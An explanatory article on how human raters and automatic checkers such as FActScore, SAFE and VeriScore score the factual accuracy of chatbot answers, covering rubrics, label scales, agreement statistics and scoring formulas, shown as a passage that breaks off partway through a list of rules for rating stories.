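# How human raters judge the factuality of text written by AI models

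## How human ratings become a factuality score

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write false sentences as fluently as true ones. To measure a model's factuality, meaning how much of what it asserts about the real world is true, researchers and developers often ask people, known as raters or annotators, to look up its claims and label them. They then turn the labels into a score, usually a percentage, and use it to compare models. Factuality is separate from usefulness and writing quality, so a reply can be factual even if it is dull or answers the wrong question.

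Raters work from a rubric, a set of written rules on what to label, which labels exist and what to skip. Rubrics differ a good deal, so a factuality percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which rubric the raters used. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of "hallucination", the usual word for model text that the facts or a source do not support. The definitions varied in what raters compared the text with, whether an error had to contradict the evidence or only lack it, and how finely raters sorted the errors. In 11 papers, it was unclear what the raters had checked the text against.

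A short invented answer shows where the choices come in. Someone asks a model for a few lines about George Harrison's first solo album and gets this:

> George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. He was 27 at the time, and no Beatle had made a solo album before. He first hummed its opening tune on a train to Liverpool. The anthem of Liverpool's football club is "You'll Never Walk Alone". Have you heard the album?

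The title and date are right. Harrison was born in February 1943, so he was 25, not 27. Suppose a web search turns up good sources for the statement about the other Beatles, but nothing that confirms or contradicts the one about the train.

### What the rater labels

A rater could give the whole answer one label. Under a strict rule, a single false statement fails the whole answer, so this one fails on Harrison's age. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to answers that models write from a supplied document, though its judges are themselves language models. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) applies it with human raters. They judge the whole answer because two passages can each be faithful to a source but convey something different once joined, if the events then come in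 the wrong order or a pronoun refers to the wrong person. A rater who saw only the separate passages would miss that. The drawback is that an answer with one wrong age scores zero, the same as an answer that is entirely invented.

Sentences are a natural smaller unit, but the second sentence about Harrison contains one false statement and one true one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, therefore use a still smaller unit, the atomic fact, which is a short sentence with one piece of information in it. *FactCorrector* (2026) still uses practically the same definition. However, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EXPERTQA*, considered splitting answers below the sentence and decided against it because rating would have become considerably more expensive.

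Splitting also involves rewriting. "He was 27 at the time" has to become "George Harrison was 27 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" before anyone can check it alone, and a careless rewrite produces a claim that the model never made. The number of facts also depends on the splitter. "Released in November 1968" counts as two facts if the splitter separates the month from the year. Here it counts as one, which gives six facts and a question.

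### True in the world, or supported by a source

Some rubrics have raters judge whether a claim is true, using any evidence they find by searching. Others have them judge whether one particular document supports the claim. People call both "factuality", but the same sentence can pass one test and fail the other.

Rashkin and colleagues worked out the document standard most carefully, in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). It starts from a sentence *s* that makes sense by itself, a time *t*, and a set of passages *P*. The sentence is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. The time matters because the truth of a sentence can depend on it. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 but true in 2021, since he died in 2001. Any rubric, whichever standard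 of truth it adopts, therefore needs a reference time, the date as of which claims are judged true or false.

Most sentences in an answer do not make sense by themselves, so the raters work in two stages. They first read the model's text, with any earlier conversation but without the source, and decide whether they can understand all of it. If they can, they then see the source and decide whether it fully supports everything the text conveys. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because raters who can see it use it to work out what an unclear "he" or "the band" refers to, and overlook that the text itself was unclear. Raters can also flag an item that is too damaged to judge, such as one with missing text, and flagged items are excluded from the score.

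Rashkin and colleagues use the example of a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's dates of birth and death, his fame as the Beatles' lead guitarist, and the title and month of his first solo album. If this paragraph is *P*, the model's title and date pass. The age of 27 fails, but 25 would have passed even though the paragraph doesn't state his age, because the framework allows simple arithmetic on the source. The statement that no Beatle had made a solo album before also fails because the paragraph doesn't support it, even though we are supposing it is true. If the paragraph had contained a wrong year, an answer that repeated it would have passed.

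Rashkin and colleagues accepted this consequence. They avoided absolute judgments of factuality, left the quality of the source to a separate measure, and called verification against a known source "necessary but not sufficient" for good text. In Malaviya and colleagues' questionnaire, raters judged separately whether the evidence supported a claim, even if that evidence was unreliable, whether the source was reliable, and whether the claim was correct.

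Researchers who use a document standard must also decide how literally raters should apply it. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people check short claims against Wikipedia, including "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, and most readers would call the claim refuted. The guidance was to mark it "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and raters were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world. A rater judging whether the claim was true in the world, rather than whether Wikipedia settled it, would have looked up her citizenship.

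The document standard is easier to repeat because two raters at least read the same pages. But the resulting score measures faithfulness to the document, which approximates truth only as far as the document is correct and complete. Min and colleagues compromise in FActScore, their measure for model-written biographies, by using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the truth.

### Yes or no, three labels, or five

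With a yes/no scale, the rater marks each claim as supported or not supported. This is quick, and the marks are easy to turn into a percentage. But Harrison's wrong age, which the evidence contradicts, gets the same mark as the story of the train, for which there is no evidence. A developer therefore can't tell from the score whether a model gets facts wrong or makes up details that can't be verified.

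Three-way labels fix this. Thorne and colleagues used "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info", and many later rubrics use similar labels. But these labels have no separate category for half-true claims. The guidelines of *CHEF* (2022), a Chinese fact-checking dataset, put claims that are mostly true, partly true, half true or partly false under "not enough information". That label therefore covers both claims with missing evidence and claims with plentiful but mixed evidence. Splitting text into single facts reduces the problem, since a single fact has fewer parts that can differ in truth, but it does not help with vague claims such as "the album sold well".

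Some rating scales measure how confident the rater is that a statement is correct, while others that look similar measure how true it is. Malaviya and colleagues gave their expert raters a confidence scale, with the options "definitely correct", "probably correct", "unsure", "likely incorrect" and "definitely incorrect". A sentence with one detail that the rater knows to be wrong belongs at the bottom of this scale, because the rater is certain that part of it is false. Fact-checking organisations more often grade the degree of truth. PolitiFact's six levels, which *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares with coarser and finer scales, run from "Pants-On-Fire" through "Half-True" to "True". A claim that the rater is sure is half true fits PolitiFact's scale better than a confidence scale.

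A confidence scale records hesitation that a yes/no label hides, but not the reason for it. "Probably correct" may mean that the sources were weak or that the rater had little time. To get a percentage, someone must decide whether "probably correct" counts as correct. Averaging the ratings avoids that decision but assumes that the steps on the scale are equally far apart. If the labels run from 1 to 5, one rater's "definitely correct" and another's "definitely incorrect" average to 3, the same as for two raters who are both unsure.

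*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) reports, from earlier work on political statements, that people tend to judge the same statements differently on different scales. Rashkin and colleagues tried a five-point scale on 200 news summaries and converted the answers back to yes or no. On 50 of the summaries, agreement with experts was slightly better than with the yes/no question, but only when the top grade alone counted as a yes, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ranking of the models stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring about rankings on one kind of text, but it doesn't justify comparing percentages across scales.

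### Not applicable, irrelevant and unsure

Three of the labels raters use most often for awkward text are easy to mix up, and the Harrison answer contains an example of each.

The right label for "Have you heard the album?" is *not applicable*, because it contains no claim about the world to check. The same label applies to other questions, commands, greetings and lines of fiction. Rashkin and colleagues likewise say that their test does not apply to plain questions and commands.

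The sentence about the football anthem makes a claim that a rater could confirm in seconds, but the claim has no bearing on the request. Min and colleagues call such facts *irrelevant*, and their raters remove them without checking them.

The train story relates to the album and could in principle be checked, but the rater found nothing that confirms or refutes it, so its label is *unsure*. Unlike the other two labels, this one depends on the rater as well as the text. A biographer of Harrison might know immediately whether the story is true.

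*A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) makes a similar separation for a different purpose. Raters there distinguish sentences without factual content from factual sentences that the public would not care to check, and they can skip a sentence if they are not confident. In other studies, a label's name is a less reliable guide to its meaning. In the questionnaire of Malaviya and colleagues, "N/A" on the question about evidence means that the link to the evidence does not work. Thorne and colleagues define "not enough information" to mean that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim, but they advised raters to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. Raters could not rule out all of Wikipedia in that time, so they must also have given the label to some claims that a longer search would have settled.

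Studies vary just as much in how they use the labels afterwards. They usually leave out text that asserts nothing. Jacovi and colleagues let a response pass if every claim in it is either grounded or doesn't need grounding, so such text doesn't count against the response. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) has separate labels for "Doesn't require attribution" and "Can't confidently assess", but when it scores raters against the gold labels, the ones it treats as correct, it merges "Doesn't require attribution" with "Inaccurate" and marks "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. That may be sensible for scoring raters, but applying the same merger to a model's score would penalise the model for asking a question.

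### From labels to a percentage

The most common score is factual precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims counted. Everything above affects one of those two numbers. The Harrison answer scores as follows. Its text is the same in every case, and its closing question is never counted as a sentence or a fact.

| Rubric | Items counted | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
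| Whole answer, one error fails it | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Sentences, web search, unsure counts against | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Single facts, Wikipedia paragraph only | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Single facts, web search, unsure counts against | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Single facts, web search, unsure left out | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Same, but the football fact stays in | 5 | 4 | 80% |

None of these rows contains a mistake. The spread is wide because the answer is short and has many awkward cases, but the direction of each effect holds generally.

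Min and colleagues combine the scores for single responses by averaging their precision, leaving out responses in which the model declined to answer. Pooling the facts from all responses can give a different figure. If a long answer has 30 of 40 facts supported and a short one 3 of 10, the average of the two precisions is 52.5%, while the pooled figure is 66%. Averaging makes each fact in the short answer count four times as much as one in the long answer, while pooling weights all facts equally. Both methods give every fact within a response the same weight, so the title of the album counts for no more than the football anthem would.

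A model can also raise its precision by saying little. If the Harrison answer had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 100%. One remedy, which *FactCorrector* sets out, is to choose a number *K* of supported facts that a full answer should contain. Recall is then the number of supported facts divided by *K*, capped at 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With *K* at 6, the full Harrison answer has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5, which gives 0.55. The one-sentence answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, which gives a lower score of 0.50. Jacovi and colleagues treat evasive answers differently, counting a response as inaccurate if it does not sufficiently address the request, however well grounded it is.

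### How far two raters agree

When several people label the same claim, a study can use the majority label, as Rashkin and colleagues do with five raters per item. It can also report how often the raters agreed. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items with matching labels. But raters can match by chance, and they often will if nearly every item gets the same label.

Cohen's kappa is the standard correction for two raters:

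kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would give the same label if each chose labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters label 100 claims as supported or not supported and agree on 90, and each rater is the one who says "supported" in five of the ten disagreements. If each marks half the claims supported, the probability that both say "supported" by chance is 0.5 × 0.5, and the probability that both say "not supported" is the same. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each marks 90 claims supported, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass,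 2004) extends this comparison to a case where each rater gives 95 of the 100 items the same label and kappa falls slightly below zero.

| Claims each rater marks supported | Both say supported | Both say not supported | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 95 | 90 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Percent agreement is 90% in every row. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and they disagree about how much of a flaw it is. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* argues against kappa because two raters may label most items the same way after correctly seeing that most items are the same, and the formula gives no credit for this agreement. In kappa's defense, the raters in the middle row each fault ten claims but coincide on only five of them, and those in the bottom row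 never fault the same claim. For anyone who wants raters to find a model's errors, that is poor agreement, which the 90% figure does not reflect.

Di Eugenio and Glass recommend reporting another figure alongside kappa, equal to twice the observed agreement minus one. This figure is 0.80 in all three rows, so comparing it with kappa shows the effect of lopsided labels. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) warns against using fixed thresholds to call a kappa value "moderate" or "substantial", because the thresholds are not universally accepted and kappa depends on the task and the mix of labels. Kappa will tend to be lower for a model whose claims are mostly true than for a less accurate one, even if the raters are equally careful.

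Related measures cover cases that Cohen's formula does not. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, such as "probably" against "definitely correct". Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. All of them measure consistency, so two raters who trust the same mistaken web page will agree even though both distort the factuality score. They also cover only the items included in the calculation. For example, Rashkin and colleagues compute agreement on the ratings that remain after flagging, so their figure does not reflect disputes over whether an item was fit to rate.

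## Biographies rated against Wikipedia

Rating a chatbot's answer claim by claim largely goes back to FActScore. Researchers who evaluate summaries had used similarly small units since 2004, but Min and colleagues applied them to long answers from commercial chatbots and paid people to check every fact. Although the models they tested are long out of date, many later studies still follow their procedure, and other researchers have used their labels to study whether a program could replace the raters.

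### What the raters did

Min and colleagues selected 183 people who had Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The sample covered five levels of fame and four world regions. They asked three systems for a biography of each person: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it answers. They excluded replies in which a system declined to write a biography.

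InstructGPT first split each biography into facts, and human annotators corrected the results. They merged facts that had been split too finely in 34% of cases and split facts further in 18%. A sentence calling Bridget Moynahan an American actress, model and producer became four facts, one for her nationality and three for her occupations. Biographies written by InstructGPT had an average of 26 facts, compared with 35 for ChatGPT and 41 for Perplexity AI.

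A second group of annotators labelled the facts. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, had passed a two-hour qualification test and earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour. Each task contained three biographies of the same person, one from each system, which saved time, presumably because raters had already read about the person when they reached the second biography. Raters marked a fact *irrelevant* if it clearly had nothing to do with the request. Otherwise they checked it against the English Wikipedia and marked it *supported* or *not supported*. *Not supported* covered both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts it does not mention.

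Rating cost about $4 per biography. Raters took about 25 minutes to rate three biographies, according to O'Connor's lecture slides, *Factuality* (2025). Three average biographies contain roughly 100 facts, so raters had about 15 seconds per fact.

### The irrelevant label and the score

Raters used the *irrelevant* label in two cases. In the first, a fact depends on an earlier one that is unsupported. In a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, the rater found no support for the statement that she had appeared in a certain programme, so they marked the next fact, that this programme is a TV show, as irrelevant. A similar fact about a programme she did appear in counted as supported. In the second case, a whole passage is about somebody else, as when a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. Perplexity AI often copied in search results that had little to do with the person.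 About a quarter of its biographies contained sentences that were irrelevant in this second way, compared with about 1% for the other two systems.

The score counts irrelevant facts as failures, even though raters skipped them. InstructGPT had 42.3% supported facts and declined 0.5% of requests. Dividing 42.3 by 99.5 gives 42.5%, its published score, so the irrelevant facts must have stayed in the denominator. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes a later open-source version, also divides by all the facts a model generated.

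| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Published FActScore | Approximate score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 65% |
| Perplexity AI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85% |

The last column is recalculated from the others. Leaving out the irrelevant facts doesn't change the ranking, but it widens Perplexity AI's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to about 21. Either method is defensible. Counting irrelevant facts penalises a system for copying in material about the wrong person, which readers would consider a fault, but it also counts one invented TV role as two errors instead of one.

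Two freelancers labelled the same facts in a tenth of the tasks. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI. Min and colleagues don't report kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the label shares in the table also hold for this tenth, chance agreement would be about 39%, 45% and 55%, and kappa would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Agreement was lowest for Perplexity AI, the most accurate system, and correcting for chance widens the gap between it and the others.

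Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements they examined to facts that are open to argument, and 21% to raters' mistakes. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer includes the word "inventor", but Fischer commercialised the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier. Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, and raters could reasonably differ on whether that makes him a producer.

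### Why biographies, and what Wikipedia leaves open

FActScore assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. Biographies roughly meet the first and third assumptions, because they consist mostly of dates, places, jobs and works, with few opinions, and Wikipedia covers people well and fairly consistently. The second assumption is a convenience, since a birthplace matters more than a minor TV appearance. Biographies also let researchers vary how well known the subject is. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure.

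Raters cannot settle a fact using a fixed source that doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues sorted 30 of Perplexity AI's "not supported" facts by what had gone wrong. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For 7 others, the main evidence against the fact was that Wikipedia didn't mention it. For example, Wikipedia's page on the actress Julia Faye does not mention the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, and the film's page does not mention her. That is decent evidence that she wasn't in it, because Wikipedia usually lists film roles. The same group includes a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. The lack of any mention proves very little here, because plenty of actors give to charity without anyone adding it to their page.

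Five of the 30 were subjective statements, and three were mistakes by the raters, typically because the information was missing from the subject's own page. For example, one rater rejected a true statement that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a fact that Wikipedia mentions only on the page about *Românul*.

Min and colleagues checked how often facts were rated unsupported only because Wikipedia lacked the information. They took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the whole web for evidence. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books mentioned but Wikipedia did not. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good enough. That may be right, but with only 30 facts checked, the share of unsupported facts that are true could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

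### A program against the raters

Human rating cost $4 a biography, so Min and colleagues built a program that checks each fact against the person's Wikipedia article. One version gave ChatGPT a score of 58.7%, almost the same as the raters' 58.3%, but much of that agreement came from errors that cancelled out. The same version scored only about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, at identifying individual unsupported facts. Because a program can match the raters' percentage while labelling individual facts differently, a serious comparison has to go fact by fact.

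Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, made such a comparison in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their automatic rater is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and removes any irrelevant to the request. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and collects the results, by default five times, then decides whether the results support the fact.

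Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on facts that the FActScore raters had labelled. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE and the raters gave the same label to 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It was also about 20 times cheaper, which works out to about 20 cents per biography instead of $4. Wei and colleagues concluded that language model agents can rate facts at a superhuman level.

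If the sample is typical, the raters had the wrong label on at least 21 facts in every 100, since they disagreed with SAFE on 28 and were judged wrong on 76% of those. Chance doesn't explain this result, because even allowing for sampling error, SAFE would be judged right in between about 66% and 84% of all disagreements. The nature of the raters' errors is much less clear. They were told to check Wikipedia, while SAFE had the results of a web search. A rater who correctly reported that Wikipedia doesn't mention Wardere's memoir followed the instructions, but would still be marked wrong if the judge accepted Google Books as a source. Wei and colleagues judged the disagreements themselves, and judges with no stake in SAFE would have made this a stronger test.

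The difference in evidence could explain anywhere from a small part of the gap to nearly all of it. About 27% of the FActScore facts are labelled "not supported". If a tenth of these are true according to the wider web, as in the check of 30 facts, that accounts for roughly 3 of the 21 errors. But Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that precision falls by about 20 points when a program re-checks biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results. An effect of that size could explain nearly the whole gap, so these estimates don't show how much of SAFE's advantage came from better judgement. Some of the disagreements may also be about relevance, because two careful raters can agree that "this programme is a TV show" is true but differ over whether it is irrelevant.

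The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in VentureBeat, had a different objection to the word "superhuman". He argued that SAFE may only have beaten underpaid crowd workers, not real fact-checkers. This underrates the raters, given their background and the qualification test. Their pace is a more serious problem than their skill, because even a professional will miss things at 15 seconds a fact. SAFE ran five searches for each fact.

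Zhao and colleagues later ran a test in which the human raters could search the whole web, as SAFE does. Three university students judged 786 facts from 18 newer biographies as supported or unsupported, after 40 minutes of training and a practice round of 50 facts. All three agreed on 685 facts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. SAFE matched their majority label on 84.5% of the facts, while FActScore's own program, which sees only Wikipedia, matched it on 70.0%. SAFE thus agreed with people more often when they could search the web too. Other changes probably also raised agreement, since the students had only two labels to choose from and a majority vote reduces the effect of one person's mistakes. Because the majority label counts as correct, this test could not have shown that a program was more accurate than the students' majority.

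Some of SAFE's errors came from reading only the short extracts that Google shows with each result. It wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, when it had four, because one extract gave "75 wins & 50 nominations" for all awards together. In this test, SAFE cost 49 cents per biography and took 29 minutes when it checked facts one at a time, while a FActScore rater took about eight minutes. SAFE is cheaper than a human rater and could check many facts at once. On this evidence, it is a good, cheap substitute for a hurried rater who can use only Wikipedia, but neither study shows that it does better than a careful person who can search the web.

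### F1@K

Wei and colleagues also changed the score. *FactCorrector* takes its remedy for short answers from their measure, F1@K, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall counted up to *K* supported facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the precision of an answer with *S* supported and *N* unsupported facts as S / (S + N). Irrelevant facts belong to neither *S* nor *N*, so they don't affect the score. The invented answer about George Harrison has three supported facts, two unsupported ones and the irrelevant one about the football anthem. FActScore's published method gives 3/6, or 50%. With *K* at 6, F1@K is 0.55. If the model added ten more true facts about Liverpool's football club, the FActScore would drop to 3/16, or 19%, while F1@K would stay at 0.55. However, padding leaves F1@K unchanged only if a person or program reliably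 labels it irrelevant. If the rater accepted all eleven football facts as supported, *S* would be 14 and F1@K would rise to 0.93.

The choice of *K* matters as much. An answer with 20 supported and 5 unsupported facts scores 0.89 if *K* is 20 and 0.45 if *K* is 64, the value that *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later automatic rater, sets *K* to the median number of facts in the answers, so adding other models to the comparison can change a model's score.

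### Harder prompts and newer models

Biographies are a narrow kind of answer, so Wei and colleagues also built LongFact, a set of about 2,000 prompts on many topics, and used SAFE to compare 13 models on it. Larger models generally made fewer errors. A language model wrote the prompts, and some are poor. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point to one that asks who Emilia Chico is, although she is not a known figure, and another about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the United States existed.

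Chen and colleagues' replacement, FACTORY, has 10,156 prompts. Language models drafted questions from Wikipedia titles, and the researchers kept those on which Meta's Llama models did badly, according to an automatic check. Then 39 annotators spent about five minutes on each prompt, checking that it asked for facts, was clear by itself, could be answered from trustworthy public sources and would not go out of date. They edited or rejected about a fifth of the prompts. A "hard" subset contains 421 prompts on which Claude and GPT models reached only about 50% precision.

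For the human ratings, Chen and colleagues gave retrieved passages to six leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They sampled 100 sentences per model from each prompt set. A program extracted the claims, and 25 raters corrected them where necessary, searched the web and rated each claim "supported", "unsupported" or "inconclusive". The raters took about 12 minutes per sentence, while the FActScore raters had taken roughly one minute per sentence, or 25 minutes for three biographies.

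| Prompt set | Typical factual precision |
|---|---|
| LongFact | over 90% |
| FactBench, hard part (another automatically built set) | about 85% |
| FACTORY | about 75% |
| FACTORY, hard subset | about 60% |

The LongFact figure is consistent with O'Connor's remark that scores are now much higher than in 2023. But the prompts, the evidence and the time per sentence have all changed since FActScore, so the rise from 58% to 90% can't be attributed entirely to better models. The hard subset consists of prompts chosen because Claude and GPT models failed on them, which partly explains why such models score only 60% on it. The 75% on the full set is less affected by this selection, although those prompts had also been filtered for difficulty.

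Chen and colleagues write that about 40% of the claims in the hard subset were "not factual". Elsewhere they describe these claims more exactly, as ones for which the raters found no support online. Inconclusive claims lower the precision just as false ones do, so an unknown share of the 40% may be true statements about obscure subjects that a rater could not confirm in the time spent.

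## When stories, advice and instructions are left out

Nearly every sentence of a biography makes a claim that someone could look up. But chatbots also write stories, give advice and explain how to cook a meal, and a rater needs a rule for sentences like "Stir in the onions". FActScore and SAFE split up an answer as if every part of it could be true or false. From a personal anecdote, for example, SAFE produced the claim "My grandpa assembled a TV". No search will find a source for that claim, so it lowers the score even if it is true. Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer built the automatic rater *VERISCORE* to leave such material out.

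### What VeriScore counts as a claim

VeriScore works much like SAFE and differs mainly in how it extracts claims. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with enough detail about time, place and so on to identify the real people or things involved. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993" describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester" describes a state. They instruct the extracting model to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. One worked example is a post about a family quarrel over wedding-cake samples. The quarrel may well have happened, but no outsider could check, so the correct output is "No verifiable claim".

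The number of checkable claims left depends heavily on the kind of text. The extractor found about 2.1 claims per sentence in model-written biographies and about 0.9 in ordinary chatbot conversations. In stories written from WritingPrompts, a set of fictional premises from Reddit, it found 0.03. These stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical one contained about one checkable claim.

To test whether people would separate checkable from uncheckable content in the same way, Song and colleagues hired three annotators and showed them 120 passages from eight sources, including Wikipedia articles, anecdotes and stories. Each passage came with two lists of claims, one from VeriScore's extractor and one from SAFE's. The annotators chose the list that better covered the checkable content and included less uncheckable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and hesitated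 over 19 of those. All three made the same choice on 99 passages, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues skipped its relevance check to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of what the annotators disliked. They also asked the annotators about checkable content, which is what VeriScore aims to extract. The result is good evidence that VeriScore's extractor does what its designers intended, but it doesn't show whether they were right to exclude errors such as a wrong cooking time.

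In a second study, three annotators judged 320 extracted claims against the search results. They found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. When all three judged the same 50 claims, they all agreed on 82%. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" for their later experiments. Some of the inconclusive claims look like fiction that the extractor should have left out. One was "Martha had passed away". Another described archaeologists digging up Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon", which reads like the opening of a story. These claims count against the model even though it may have done what the user wanted.

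Other researchers make very different choices about what to leave out. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) used the same language model to run six methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One method, their own Claimify, also discards sentences that are too ambiguous to interpret.

| Method | Share of sentences in which it finds a claim |
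|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.7% |
| DnD | 96.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 71.5% |
| AFaCTA | 70.9% |
| Claimify | 58.3% |
| VeriScore | 40.4% |

Even when the texts were answers to questions rather than stories, the share of sentences with nothing to rate for factuality ranged from about 1% to 60%, depending on the method. People also find it hard to decide which sentences can be rated. Three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences from these answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements. It reached 0.86 for the labels they felt confident about.

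### Zero, not applicable and pass

VeriScore leaves out fictional claims, but it still scores responses that contain only fictional claims. F1@K, the combined score for precision and recall, is zero whenever a response has no supported claims, so a story with nothing to check gets the same score as an answer in which every claim is unsupported.

Stories with a few facts in them also do badly. Suppose a story makes three claims about real places, the evidence supports all three, and *K*, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, is 10:

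precision = 3/3 = 1

recall = 3/10 = 0.3

F1@10 = (2 × 1 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) = 0.46

A reader who saw a score of 0.46 would guess that the model had got a good deal wrong, even though it had made no factual errors. It makes sense to expect ten facts from an explanation of photosynthesis, but not from a ghost story.

A zero reflects accuracy, because it means that a rater looked for supported claims and found none. "Not applicable" means that there were no claims to check, so the response should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Some researchers instead count such text as passing, as Jacovi and colleagues do with responses in which no claim needs grounding. *SCRIBE* (2025) treats "actionability" similarly in its rubric for answers to students' questions. If a question calls for no action, the response is marked YES, so it gets credit for something it didn't need to do.

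The way stories are counted affects the score even when they are a small minority. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 70 are accurate, 20 are inaccurate and 10 are stories with no checkable claims. The score is 70% if the stories count as inaccurate and 80% if they count as accurate. If they are rated not applicable and left out, it is 77.8%, since 70 of the remaining 90 responses are accurate.

Song and colleagues ran 16 models on 50 WritingPrompts premises each. The models scored between 1.9 and 13.3 out of 100, while GPT-4o, the best model on the fact-seeking sets, averaged 66.5 on those. *K* was set to 1, the median number of claims per story, so a story had full recall if it contained at least one supported claim and zero otherwise. Average recall is therefore the share of stories with a supported claim. DBRX, an open model from Databricks, came first with 9 such stories out of 50. GPT-4o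 had 4, and Claude 3 Opus came last with 2, although it was third best on the fact-seeking sets. The ranking thus depends on a few stories that happened to mention something true. Story length doesn't explain it, since GPT-4o's stories were nearly twice as long as DBRX's.

Song and colleagues read the claims that the program had extracted from two models' stories and found that 71% of GPT-4o's and 83% of Gemma's were at least checkable in principle. They took the low scores as a sign that the method works on fiction, because it found few supported facts where few should exist. That is a fair test of the extractor, but it doesn't measure how factual the models are, and they sensibly kept WritingPrompts out of the main average.

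Length did change the ranking on FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers. The evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's, yet GPT-4o scored 58 and Haiku 78. GPT-4o averaged 3.4 claims per answer, too few for full recall with *K* at 4, while Haiku averaged 5.5. Song and colleagues concluded that a fair comparison must account for length. They also saw a drawback in forcing models to write equally long answers, since people don't use chatbots that way and padding tends to add errors.

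### Four rules for raters

One rule is to exclude the whole response. *InterMT* (2025), a project that collected people's preferences between chatbot answers, has a category of "ungradable" questions that includes "highly subjective tasks, such as creative writing, where there is no objective standard" for quality. This rule is quick to apply, and two raters will usually agree on whether something is a story. It also prevents anyone from mistaking a story's score for a measure of accuracy. However, it means that no one checks any real facts in the text.

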